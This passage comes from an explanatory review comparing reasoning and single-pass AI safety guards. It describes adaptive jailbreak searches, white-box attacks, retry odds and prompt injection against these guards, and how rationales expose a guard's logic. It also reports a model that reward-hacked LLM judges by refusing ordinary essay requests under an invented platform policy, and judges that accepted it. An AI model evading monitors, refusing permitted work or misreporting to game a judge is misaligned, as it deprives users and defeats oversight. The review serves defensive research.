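Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop almost disappears, because the model caught few harmful prompts in either group. But the drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 are real and as large as before.

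Young suggests that the guards may have seen the public prompts in training, but says he can't prove it. BELLS-O offers a partial check because it includes some plain requests its researchers wrote by hand. Qwen3Guard caught 91.0% of those and 97.9% of the ones from existing datasets. That 7-point difference is much smaller than the 61 points estimated here, so new prompts alone don't make this guard fail. The business and research framing probably matters more.

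Some of the new prompts are also hard to label without context. In one example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. This could be an ordinary question or the start of a fraud, and a guard given only the message can't determine which. Reasoning might help a guard identify the possibility of fraud, but it can't supply the missing facts.

Young's test can't show whether reasoning would have helped the guards, because he limited every reply to 128 tokens, which would cut off a typical full rationale before the verdict. Some guards also sometimes answered the user's request instead of judging it. Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its replies, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did it in 11.1%.

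### Other differences that can look like an effect of reasoning

If a reasoning guard beats a single-pass classifier in one of these benchmarks, at least five differences besides the reasoning could explain the result. Both studies show how large the effects of these differences can be.

| Difference | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Waibl and colleagues count Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's "controversial" label as harmful instead of safe | Detection on plain requests rises from 82.3% to 94.9% |
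| Prompt format | Young gives ShieldGemma 2B seven different prompt templates | Accuracy ranges from 48.6% to 69.3% |
| Size | Waibl and colleagues compare Ministral 14B with Ministral 3B on jailbreaks | The larger model catches 6 points fewer harmful prompts and flags 20 points fewer harmless ones |
| Training | Waibl and colleagues test gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on plain requests | Detection is 61.9% for the general model and 89.0% for the guard |
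| Contamination | Waibl and colleagues reword test prompts that a Mistral model had written | Ministral 3B's detection falls from 97% to 94% |

The training example needs some care, because gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the plain requests, and its score excludes them. The contamination example is unusual because Ministral 3B apparently recognised something in the style of text from a related model, which didn't require having seen the test prompts. Its score fell after the rewording, while no other guard's score changed much.

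A difference in threshold can also be mistaken for an effect of size. Young found that Llama Guard 3 1B was more accurate than the 8B version, at 59.9% against 48.4%, and took this as a sign that smaller guards may generalise better. But the smaller guard passed only 64% of harmless prompts, while the larger one passed 97%. The test had nearly twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, so a guard that flags more of everything gets a higher score.

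Most of these effects are many times larger than the 0.9 points of F1 that full rationales added to the Llama guard in NVIDIA's matched comparison, so a ranking of unrelated guards is very unlikely to reveal a benefit or harm of that size. Running one guard with reasoning on and off, as ServiceNow and Artificial Analysis did, avoids most of the problem. NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis' partner, has an interest in the outcome of the Artificial Analysis comparison because it makes one of the guards tested.

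## Attackers who adapt to the classifier

Nearly every test so far used prompts written without reference to the guard under test. A determined attacker sends a request, sees the response, changes the wording and tries again. The attacker's success depends heavily on how much each response reveals and how many attempts the operator allows.

### What a response reveals

An attacker who sees the classifier's score can tell whether a change of wording helped. A bare verdict carries at most one bit of information. With a threshold of 0.5, texts that score 0.95 and 0.51 are both flagged, and the attacker can't tell that the second nearly passed.

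Hiding a classifier's score slows an attacker's search but doesn't prevent it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports that an automated search from the UK AI Security Institute beat both GPT-5's input classifier and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers using only flagged-or-not verdicts. Human red-teamers, however, had found no universal jailbreak for the prototype described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

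The operator can also limit how many verdicts anyone gets. If it closes an account after five flags, an attacker whose search runs through 100,000 flagged attempts would need 20,000 accounts, which may be harder to obtain than the money for the queries. An attacker who sees only five scores or verdicts can learn little from them. The limit doesn't help if the attacker can download the classifier and test it in private.

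False positives limit how strict such a rule can be. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, a five-flag limit would eventually shut out many honest users. A lower rate would let the operator act sooner on repeated flags. If written reasons lowered the rate, they could make a system harder to attack even without catching more jailbreaks. In ServiceNow's comparison, however, switching reasoning on did not lower it for either guard.

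### Retrying against a guard that samples its output

The book club example showed that an attacker can sometimes get past a guard that samples its output at random just by sending the same request again. If the guard misses the request with probability p each time, the chance of at least one miss in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 10%, that comes to 65% over ten attempts. An operator could run the guard three times on each attempt and take the majority verdict. The request then passes only if at least two of the three runs miss it, which has probability

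3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 10%, this is 2.8% per attempt and 25% over ten attempts. A stricter rule flags the request if any of the three runs flags it.

| Invented figures | One run | Majority of three | Any flag in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request missed in 10% of runs: passes one attempt | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Same request: passes at least once in ten attempts | 65% | 25% | 1% |
| Request missed in 60% of runs: passes one attempt | 60% | 65% | 22% |
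| Harmless request flagged in 2% of runs: wrongly flagged | 2% | 0.1% | 6% |

In the first two rows, majority voting improves the results, and its only drawback appears to be that it triples the computation. But it makes the results slightly worse for a request that the guard misses more often than not, which is the kind an adaptive attacker looks for. The stricter rule still helps with such requests, but it produces roughly three times as many false alarms.

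Majority voting works better when combined with account limits. If an account closes at its third flag, someone retrying the request that passes 10% of the time has a 27% chance of getting it through before the account closes. Majority voting lowers that chance to 8%.

These figures all assume independent runs, which is optimistic for the defender. Three rationales from the same model can all rely on the same false claim, and if the runs always agreed, voting would not help. The attempts may not be independent either. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one who keeps sending near-copies of a hopeless request will succeed less often.

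A published bypass rate of 10% could mean that every request has a 10% chance of passing on each try, in which case ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one pass. It could also mean that a tenth of the requests always pass and the rest never do, in which case retrying doesn't help. A benchmark would have to run each item several times to distinguish the two.

An operator can make even a reasoning guard deterministic, so that the same text always gets the same verdict and an attacker who is blocked has to find new wording. But a text that gets past such a guard once will also work for everyone who copies it. Single-pass classifiers are easy to run deterministically, because the operator can compare the score with a threshold instead of sampling a verdict.

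### Single-pass guards under a targeted attack

Attackers are best placed when they have full access to the guard's weights. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four guard models and its own defence, LADE, in this setting. LADE, which uses no separate guard model, reads the probabilities that the protected model gives to the possible first tokens of its reply, and blocks the request if they resemble the pattern for known harmful requests.

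The test used 50 harmful prompts, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the protected model and the same attack budget for every defence. The table gives the share of attacked prompts that each defence still detected. The attack targeted only the protected model in the middle column, and both the model and the defence in the last column.

| Defence | Detected, attack on the protected model only | Detected, attack adapted to the defence |
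|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

Llama Guard 3 went from catching every prompt to catching one in 50. The middle column alone would have made it look perfectly robust. Some percentages in that column can't come from 50 prompts, so the column probably pools a larger set, but the drops in detection are far too large for this to matter.

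The attacker's access is realistic for these guards because their weights are public, but it would be less realistic for a private classifier that returns only verdicts. The table also measures only detection. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that a prompt that passes a filter still has to get the main model to produce something harmful.

Lee and colleagues offer an explanation for LADE's lead. An attacker can fool a separate guard more or less independently of the protected model. To evade LADE, the attacker has to change the protected model's first-token probabilities while still getting that model to comply, and these two aims can conflict. If this explanation is right, robustness depends on where the defence gets its signal, and a reasoning guard that runs as a separate model would lack the same protection.

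LADE's 48% detection rate depends on the strength of the attack, though. Lee and colleagues later added examples of successful evasions to the patterns that LADE compares against, and ran a stronger attack. The original version detected only 24% of the prompts, half its earlier rate, while the updated version detected 48%. WildGuard's 22% could also fall under a stronger attack, since such tests show only how well a defence withstood the attacks used in them.

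In a separate test on one family of jailbreaks, the update raised detection of new examples from 42.0% to 93.5%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 2.2% to 5.4%.

Lee and colleagues tested only guards that give a verdict without first writing reasons. Their results show that these single-pass guards can fail badly under a targeted attack, but not that reasoning guards would do better. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) tested a reasoning guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, and its attack evaded that guard about as reliably as it did four much smaller single-pass guards.

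### Reasoning models defending themselves

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of o1-preview and o1-mini, provided much of the early support for the idea that longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. The researchers varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The models had to resist the attacks themselves, without a separate safety classifier.

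More reasoning made the model much harder to attack when the rules were clear. In one set of tasks, the model solved an arithmetic problem while the attacker's text pushed it towards a wrong answer, such as 42. For a given strength of attack, the success rate tended towards zero as reasoning increased. Attacks hidden in web pages followed a similar pattern. Even attackers who could directly alter the model's input vectors generally did worse when the model reasoned for longer, although strong enough attacks of this kind still often succeeded.

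Some attacks were exceptions, becoming more successful with a little extra reasoning and then less successful with more, apparently because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all. The study also found that an attacker could try to make the model reason less, but this attack is easier to spot because an operator can watch for unusually short reasoning.

Extra reasoning gave little protection against harmful requests when an automated attacker could rephrase them. The attacker had up to 25 attempts and usually succeeded within a few, at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity: once the attacker removed any sign of bad intent, the request often concerned information that also had legitimate uses, and answering it might not have broken OpenAI's policy. If they are right, the automated grader counted some acceptable replies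 as successful attacks. Their explanation is plausible, but safety classifiers face the same ambiguity all the time, and reasoning can't resolve it when the policy doesn't define what is allowed.

Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other levels. The third column below is calculated from the second, assuming a constant chance of success per attempt.

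| Level of reasoning | Average attempts per success | Implied chance per attempt | Share of prompts from other levels that also worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 11.0 | 9% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6% | 20% |
| 5 (most) | 22.6 | 4% | 19% |

The attacker needed about twice as many attempts at level 5, which had the most reasoning, as at level 1, which had the least. Someone with ten tries would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once at level 1 and a 36% chance at level 5, by the formula for repeated attempts. This is a real improvement if it holds up, but 20 successes per level is a small sample, and levels 2 to 4 hardly differ.

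Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea again in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, using 12 open models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to about 75%, and its success at keeping a secret in its instructions rose from around 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed near 70%.

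Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on injected instructions to their prompts, which explicitly told the model to ignore any other instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the model more chance to recall and apply that rule. This matches the pattern in OpenAI's study, and it fits NVIDIA's matched comparison, where rationales helped the Llama guard more with custom policies than with ordinary moderation. However, Wu and colleagues used fixed test sets, so we can infer little from their results about attackers who adapt to the model's defences.

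They also found that the benefit reversed if the attacker could read the reasoning. When they counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained the forbidden material, one model's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer. The argument resembles the one for repeated attempts. If every token has at least a small chance p of revealing something, the chance of a leak in L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

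*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) later proposed that more computation for reasoning helps most when training has already made a model robust enough to follow safety instructions on attacked inputs. Less robust models also benefited, but only against weaker attacks, which were closer to what they had seen in training. This would mean that longer reasoning does little to help a guard trained on a narrow set of rationales resist an unfamiliar attack.

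*RAPO* (2026) found that refusals contained a higher share of reasoning about safety than successful jailbreaks did, and that this share fell as attacks became more complex. A chatbot has to reason about the user's task as well as whether to do it. A guard only has to reason about safety, so it might avoid this problem, although the gpt-oss-safeguard result suggests that focusing on safety isn't enough. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026) still described it as unclear whether longer thinking helps models resist manipulation.

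The evidence is less favorable to reasoning when the models act as detectors. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested how well Gemini, Claude and GPT models identified prompt attacks with and without thinking, and every model had a higher F1 without it. The comparison used a single threshold of 0.5, so part of the difference could come from how readily each mode flags anything. It also used only modest amounts of thinking. Still, the result suggests that the gains in OpenAI's study don't automatically carry over to models that judge other people's text.

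### Training models against reasoning judges

The closest thing to a long adaptive attack on matched reasoning and non-reasoning classifiers is an experiment on judges of answer quality. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge, which researchers call reward hacking, so it acts like an attacker who sees the score.

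The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the stronger judge and treated its scores as correct. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through a round of reinforcement learning.

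They then trained three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) against each main type of judge for up to 1,200 steps. During training, gpt-oss-120b scored each model's answers to 1,000 new prompts, to check whether the answers were improving or only getting higher scores from the smaller judge.

Models trained with non-reasoning judges learned only to score well with those judges. Most eventually got the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell sharply. This happened with judges of every size, though it took longer with larger ones. With 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The smallest reasoning judge did better than its non-reasoning counterpart but still failed by the end.

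A fixed test would not have shown most of this difference. The table shows how closely several judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened to the models trained against those judges.

| Judge | Written reasoning | Agreement | Models' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | none | 87.8 | rose, then fell sharply |
| Qwen3-14B with a rubric for each prompt | none | 89.7 | rose, then fell sharply |
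| Qwen3-8B, not trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | its own | 86.0 | never reached a high level |
| Qwen3-8B, low effort | about 43 tokens | 79.9 | reward hacking, worse than at medium effort |
| Qwen3-8B, medium effort | about 200 tokens | 86.0 | better, but below high effort on average |
| Qwen3-8B, high effort | about 980 tokens | 89.3 | kept rising |

The rubric result contrasts with Jayarao and colleagues' fixed test, where a checklist helped a judge more than thinking did. Here the judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more often than the best reasoning judge did, but models trained against the rubric judge still learned to exploit it.

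When the researchers read the answers, they found that the high scores were undeserved, which weakens this evidence for reasoning. The Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it claimed that platform policy prohibited such essays, made up a policy to that effect, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers checked more than 100 examples, and the model did much the same in all of them.

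gpt-oss-120b gave the essay refusal a 9. Its reasoning treated the invented policy as real, concluded that the request broke it, and called the refusal correct. This is the failure that the book club example illustrated, in which a rationale repeats the attacker's framing and the verdict follows from it. The judge's instructions already contained rules against such tricks, and gpt-oss-120b still missed this one after the researchers rewrote them to target it specifically.

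The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a different OpenAI model that was not used in the training. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, the Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and o4-mini at 79.8%.

The reasoning judges therefore weren't harder to fool in the sense that matters for safety, since models exploited both kinds. The answers that fooled the reasoning judges also fooled gpt-oss-120b, which could detect the ones that fooled the non-reasoning judges. This is probably because the reasoning judges had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b and had picked up its blind spots. Reasoning judges that hadn't learned from its reasoning gave no protection against answers it could detect, so writing reasons can't have been enough by itself.

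These results may not carry over directly to safety guards. The judges rated the quality of answers, not whether content was harmful. The models in training received finely graded scores on more than a million answers and couldn't be banned, so they got far more feedback than the user of a deployed guard would. They were also free to write anything that scored well, whereas someone trying to get past a guard has to keep the harmful request intact and can't use a refusal, however highly the judge rates it.

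A guard trained on another model's rationales may share that model's blind spots. GuardReasoner was trained on rationales from GPT-4o, and NVIDIA's guards were trained on rationales from DeepSeek-R1. If an operator uses the teacher model to double-check such a guard's decisions, the teacher may not catch what the guard missed.

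## Whether the written reasoning decides the verdict, and what it exposes

Writing reasons can make a guard harder to evade only if the reasons can change the verdict. In the book club example, suppose the guard writes "the reader wants the name of the person arrested at the end" and then flags the request. Writing that sentence helped only if the guard would otherwise have been less likely to flag it. In the matched comparisons, average scores were similar with and without reasoning, but reasoning could still have changed individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

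A more direct test is to stop a model partway through its reasoning, make it answer immediately, and repeat this several times. If the answers agree with one another and with the answer after the full reasoning, the remaining reasoning made no difference in that case.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora of Princeton used this method in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026). They tested four open-weight chat models that reason before replying (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b), not separate guards, and recorded whether each model refused or complied. The main test set had 2,500 harmful prompts, at least 2,000 of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts of the kind that models often refuse by mistake. Four guard models voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

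### Predicting a refusal before the reasoning starts

The researchers first fitted a linear probe to each model's internal vector at the first token of its reasoning, to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. They measured the probe's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

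AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models. A similar classifier that saw only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance, so the information was in the vector rather than the word. Probes at earlier positions did poorly over most of the prompt but much better near its end, which suggests that the signal forms as the model finishes processing the prompt.

With a threshold to separate predicted refusals from predicted compliance, the probe was right 76% to 88% of the time, with the two outcomes weighted equally.

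An outcome that can be predicted this early may still be correct, and the researchers say that some prompts are clear enough to need no deliberation. Predicting the outcome early also doesn't show that the written reasoning has no effect on it. A teacher can often tell which pupils will solve an equation before they start, but those pupils may still need to write out the steps to solve it.

### How soon the outcome settles

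The next experiment cut the reasoning short. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight separate pieces of reasoning and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final replies from each cut-off point. If q is the share of those eight replies that are refusals, then

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

where the average runs over the different pieces of reasoning. The factor of 4 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

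| Refusals among eight replies | q | 4q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.125 or 0.875 | 0.44 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

If every reply were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875, since eight tosses don't always split evenly. The measured average was below 0.2 for all four models after only 20% of the reasoning, and it fell further as the models kept more of it. Even one reply whose outcome differs from the other seven gives 0.44, so an average below 0.2 means that all eight outcomes matched at more than half of the cut-off points.

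The researchers conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning. Continuation variance alone can't fully support that, because it measures only whether replies from the same cut-off point agree. Eight refusals at 20% and eight compliant replies at 100% would both score zero, even though the outcome had reversed. The useful reasoning could also happen in the first fifth. The models could write up to 16,384 tokens, so a fifth of their reasoning may be longer than everything a typical reasoning guard writes.

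Turning thinking off avoids both problems. The researchers sampled 32 replies per prompt with thinking and 32 without, and compared the majority outcomes. Depending on the model and prompt type, 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same label.

That leaves 3% to 30% that flipped, which is too many to say that thinking has no effect. With thinking on, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both kinds of prompt, so the effect was much like moving a classifier's threshold. Forcing the models to think beyond their natural stopping point changed little.

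### Sentences that matter and sentences that don't

Reasoning often looks as though the model is weighing a request, with sentences that lean towards refusing and then towards helping. To test whether these shifts affect the reply, the researchers had three frontier models label the stance of each sentence in reasoning from 500 prompts. They then sampled 100 replies from just before each shift and 100 from just after it.

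Only 15% to 34% of the pieces of reasoning contained a swing. Between 71% and 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the chance of refusal, and around three quarters happened when at least 95% of the replies already had the same outcome. Of the swings that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text implied. So what the models write can change whether they refuse, but it rarely does.

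Prompting the models to deliberate didn't help much. The study tested three methods that insert safety reminders or self-checks while the model thinks. One of them, which starts the reasoning with a sentence about safety, cut Olmo's compliance with harmful prompts from 71% to 31% but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 49%. It also reduced the number of swings in the reasoning. Neither these three methods nor the six training methods tested improved both error rates for any model.

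### Do guards behave the same way?

The Princeton results are a reason to test guards in the same way, but they are only indirect evidence of what such tests would find, because a guard just has to classify a text and doesn't have to plan a helpful answer.

Na ran two tests on a GuardReasoner model. In the first, he had the guard write new rationales for the same inputs and took a majority vote over the resulting verdicts. The verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. In the second, he fitted a linear probe at the point where the guard gives its verdict and applied it to earlier points in the rationale. The probe's average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the verdict is effectively settled before the guard writes its rationale, which justifies the verdict rather than producing it.

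In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) repeated the resampling with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which reads images as well as text. Two independent rationales led to different verdicts for 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of image inputs. Rationale length had almost no correlation with whether the verdict was right.

The rationale could still affect the verdict despite these low rates. Suppose the book club guard always works out that the cake request asks for the murderer's name, and flags it for that reason. Resampling the rationale would then never change the verdict, even though the guard would have passed the request without a rationale. Na's argument holds only if the verdict after reasoning matches the one the guard would have given immediately, but resampling compares only verdicts given after reasoning. A better test would be to replace the rationale with one that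 reaches the opposite conclusion and see whether the verdict changes.

Na also found that GuardReasoner-VL puts only about 6% of its attention on the image when it gives its verdict, compared with 47% if attention were spread evenly. He takes this as a sign that the guard makes little use of the image, though he acknowledges that attention alone doesn't prove this. The low share could equally mean that the guard is relying on its own written description of the image, in which case the rationale would matter a great deal.

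An average disagreement rate can hide weak spots, just as an average bypass rate can. A rate of 2.5% could mean that the verdict is a coin toss for 5% of texts and never changes for the rest. An attacker would look for texts in that 5%.

In at least one guard, reasoning clearly does change verdicts, since Granite Guardian 3.3 caught fewer attacks when ServiceNow switched it on.

The strongest objection to the Princeton study is that most of its prompts may have been too easy for reasoning to matter. The study cites earlier work on reasoning problems, in which probes could often predict the answer to easy questions before the model had written anything, but were much less accurate on hard ones. Custom policies, where rationales helped NVIDIA's Llama guard most, may be a harder case, and Na suggests that prompts with ambiguous intent are another. None of these studies cut short a guard's reasoning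 on a disguised request under an unfamiliar policy, which is where the case for reasoning is best.

### Rationales that don't match the verdict

Operators who want to use a rationale to understand a guard need to know whether the rationale is faithful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects "the reasoning process behind its prediction". A rationale can be entirely true and support the right verdict but still be unfaithful, because the guard may have reached the verdict some other way. According to Islam and colleagues, developers of reasoning guards generally don't test for faithfulness.

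Failures are easiest to spot when the rationale and the verdict disagree. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of disagreement. In under-enforcement, the guard identifies a harmful risk in its rationale but passes the text. In over-enforcement, it gives reasons for allowing the text but blocks it. A guard with ordinary training on rationales made both errors. Islam and colleagues found similar disagreements in about 15% of ARBITER's outputs.

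In under-enforcement, a guard does the hard part of recognising what the attacker wants but fails to act on it. To reduce such errors, ConsisGuard was trained on rationales that apply the policy correctly and lead to the stated verdict. Training also pushed the guard's internal activity, both while it writes reasons and while it gives a verdict, towards the pattern seen in consistent examples. Both kinds of error became less common, but accuracy rose only slightly. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 81.6 on harmful prompts, compared with 80.8 for GuardReasoner 8B. A rationale that agrees with its verdict may still be unfaithful, since a guard can learn to write a matching justification for a decision it reached on other grounds.

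A rationale can also be wrong about the content. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied guards that judge images with text, such as memes. They split each rationale into claims about the image and had a verifier check them. When a 7-billion-parameter model reasoned before its verdict, the image supported 73% to 81% of the claims on average, depending on the dataset. A 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on all four datasets.

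More accurate verdicts didn't mean more accurate reasons. Letting the 32-billion-parameter model inspect parts of the image raised its accuracy on a dataset of misogynistic memes from 69% to 83%, but the share of its claims that were supported fell from 81% to 74%. The models were also more likely to describe nonexistent harm in innocent content than to miss harm in harmful content. Guards that read only text can't misdescribe a picture, so these rates may not apply to them, but the results suggest that a guard's reasons shouldn't be judged by the accuracy of its verdicts.

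### What a rationale exposes to an attacker

If a classifier's written reasoning can affect its verdict, an attacker can try to change the verdict by manipulating the reasoning, as happened with the judge that treated an invented policy as real.

OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard includes scores from a test of prompt-injection hijacking, where higher is better. The operator's instructions, given in the system message, forbid the model to say a certain phrase unless a secret condition holds. The user's message tries to make the model say it anyway.

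| Model | Prompt-injection hijacking | Keeping the system message secret |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.780 | 0.832 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.728 | 0.993 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.639 | 0.881 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.512 | 0.867 |

Training OpenAI's two safeguard models to apply safety policies made both worse at resisting injected instructions, and the smaller one failed nearly half the time. The larger one became much better at keeping its instructions secret, so it hadn't simply stopped following the system message. OpenAI says it doesn't know why the safeguard models tend to do worse on this group of tests.

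The comparison shows that training a model to be a guard doesn't automatically teach it to ignore instructions from people it shouldn't trust, which a guard needs to do with every text it reads. The scores don't measure evasion, because OpenAI tested the models in chat, not while they were classifying content. The comparison also doesn't show that reasoning caused the drop, since the original gpt-oss models reason too.

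Showing the rationale to users creates a separate problem, whether or not the rationale affects the verdict. The book club reader who gets a bare refusal learns only that his request failed. If the refusal includes the reason, "the answer would name the murderer, so clause 1 applies," he also learns which rule he broke and how the guard detected the cake disguise. That can help an honest reader ask a better question, but also help a dishonest one choose a better disguise. Operators can avoid most of the risk by storing the full rationale and showing users only a general category. That doesn't work for a guard with public weights, since an attacker can run a copy and read everything it writes.

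Reasoning also takes time. On one graphics processor, Na found that GuardReasoner-VL-3B took about 10 seconds per verdict and wrote around 238 tokens. His own single-pass guard, ResponseGuard, took 68 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check a reply again after every sentence. ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful replies before they finished, but at that setting it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, which most products couldn't tolerate.

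Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile content can delay a reasoning guard's verdict by making it reason at excessive length. A time limit prevents endless reasoning, but the operator must then choose whether to pass or block unfinished cases. Passing them gives attackers a way around the guard, while blocking them lets attackers disrupt the service for honest users. Operators largely avoid this choice with a single-pass classifier, because its running time depends on the length of the input and not on how much it writes.

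### What a rationale gives the operator

Although written reasons carry these risks, they also help operators review decisions. How accurately they must reflect the way the classifier reached its verdict depends on how the operator wants to use them.

Appeals are the least demanding use of a written rationale. A moderator who reviews a blocked request has both the request and the policy, and can check whether the rationale makes a good case for blocking it. The argument has to be sound, but it doesn't have to be the reason the guard blocked the request. An explanation written afterwards, and only when an auditor asks for it, would be enough, as Na suggests and REALGUARD already allows.

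Moderators still need to be careful with a guard's explanations. Liu and colleagues, who had people assess 386 of REALGUARD's, warn that fluent ones can support incorrect decisions. An attacker's false claim might even mislead the guard and then, through its rationale, the moderator. Reading the original request before the rationale should reduce that risk.

Finding mistakes in a policy is harder, because the operator needs to know what caused the verdict. Suppose the book club's guard starts blocking harmless questions about last chapters and cites clause 2 each time. If the guard is reacting to the words "last chapter", rewriting clause 2 won't help. To check, the operator can remove the clause and rerun the same questions. If the guard still blocks them, the rationale was wrong about the cause. Even an unreliable rationale saves work here, because it suggests which clause to test first.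 OpenAI says that understanding how its safeguard models reason about policies is critical to using them well, though it warns that their reasoning can misstate the policy.

Rationales could also help an operator find successful evasions. When a guard under-enforces, the logs contain a rationale that describes a harm, followed by the verdict "safe". Software could search for these mismatches and send them to a moderator. It would miss attacks that also made the rationale wrong, since the rationale and the verdict would then agree.

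This last benefit takes extra compute, because an operator searching for evasions needs rationales for content that the guard passed. The guard therefore has to write out its reasoning for all traffic, or at least for a random sample of it. Writing explanations only on request would produce plenty for false alarms but almost none for evasions, since people appeal when they are blocked but not after getting a jailbreak through.

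## Hardened classifiers without reasoning, and systems that combine both kinds

Llama Guard and the other single-pass guards tested so far failed badly against some disguises, and did worse against attacks aimed at them directly. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers don't write reasons either, but they withstood thousands of hours of paid attacks. Their performance is the best evidence that a classifier can be hard to evade even if it doesn't write out its reasoning.

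They are also narrower than Llama Guard, which covers many kinds of harm. Anthropic built them only to stop detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Training examples from a written list of rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

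A language model without safety training then wrote requests for every category on the list, along with harmless and harmful replies. Anthropic translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. To reduce false alarms, it added ordinary harmless requests.

This addresses one cause of Llama Guard's failures, which was that its training data included too few disguised requests. But Anthropic has to generate new examples and retrain whenever the rules change, which an operator of gpt-oss-safeguard does not have to do.

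The first version had separate classifiers for the request and the reply. After each token of the reply, the reply classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply if that estimate crossed a threshold. Writing a rationale after each token would be far too slow for this.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so some of its robustness may have come from flagging more content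 overall.

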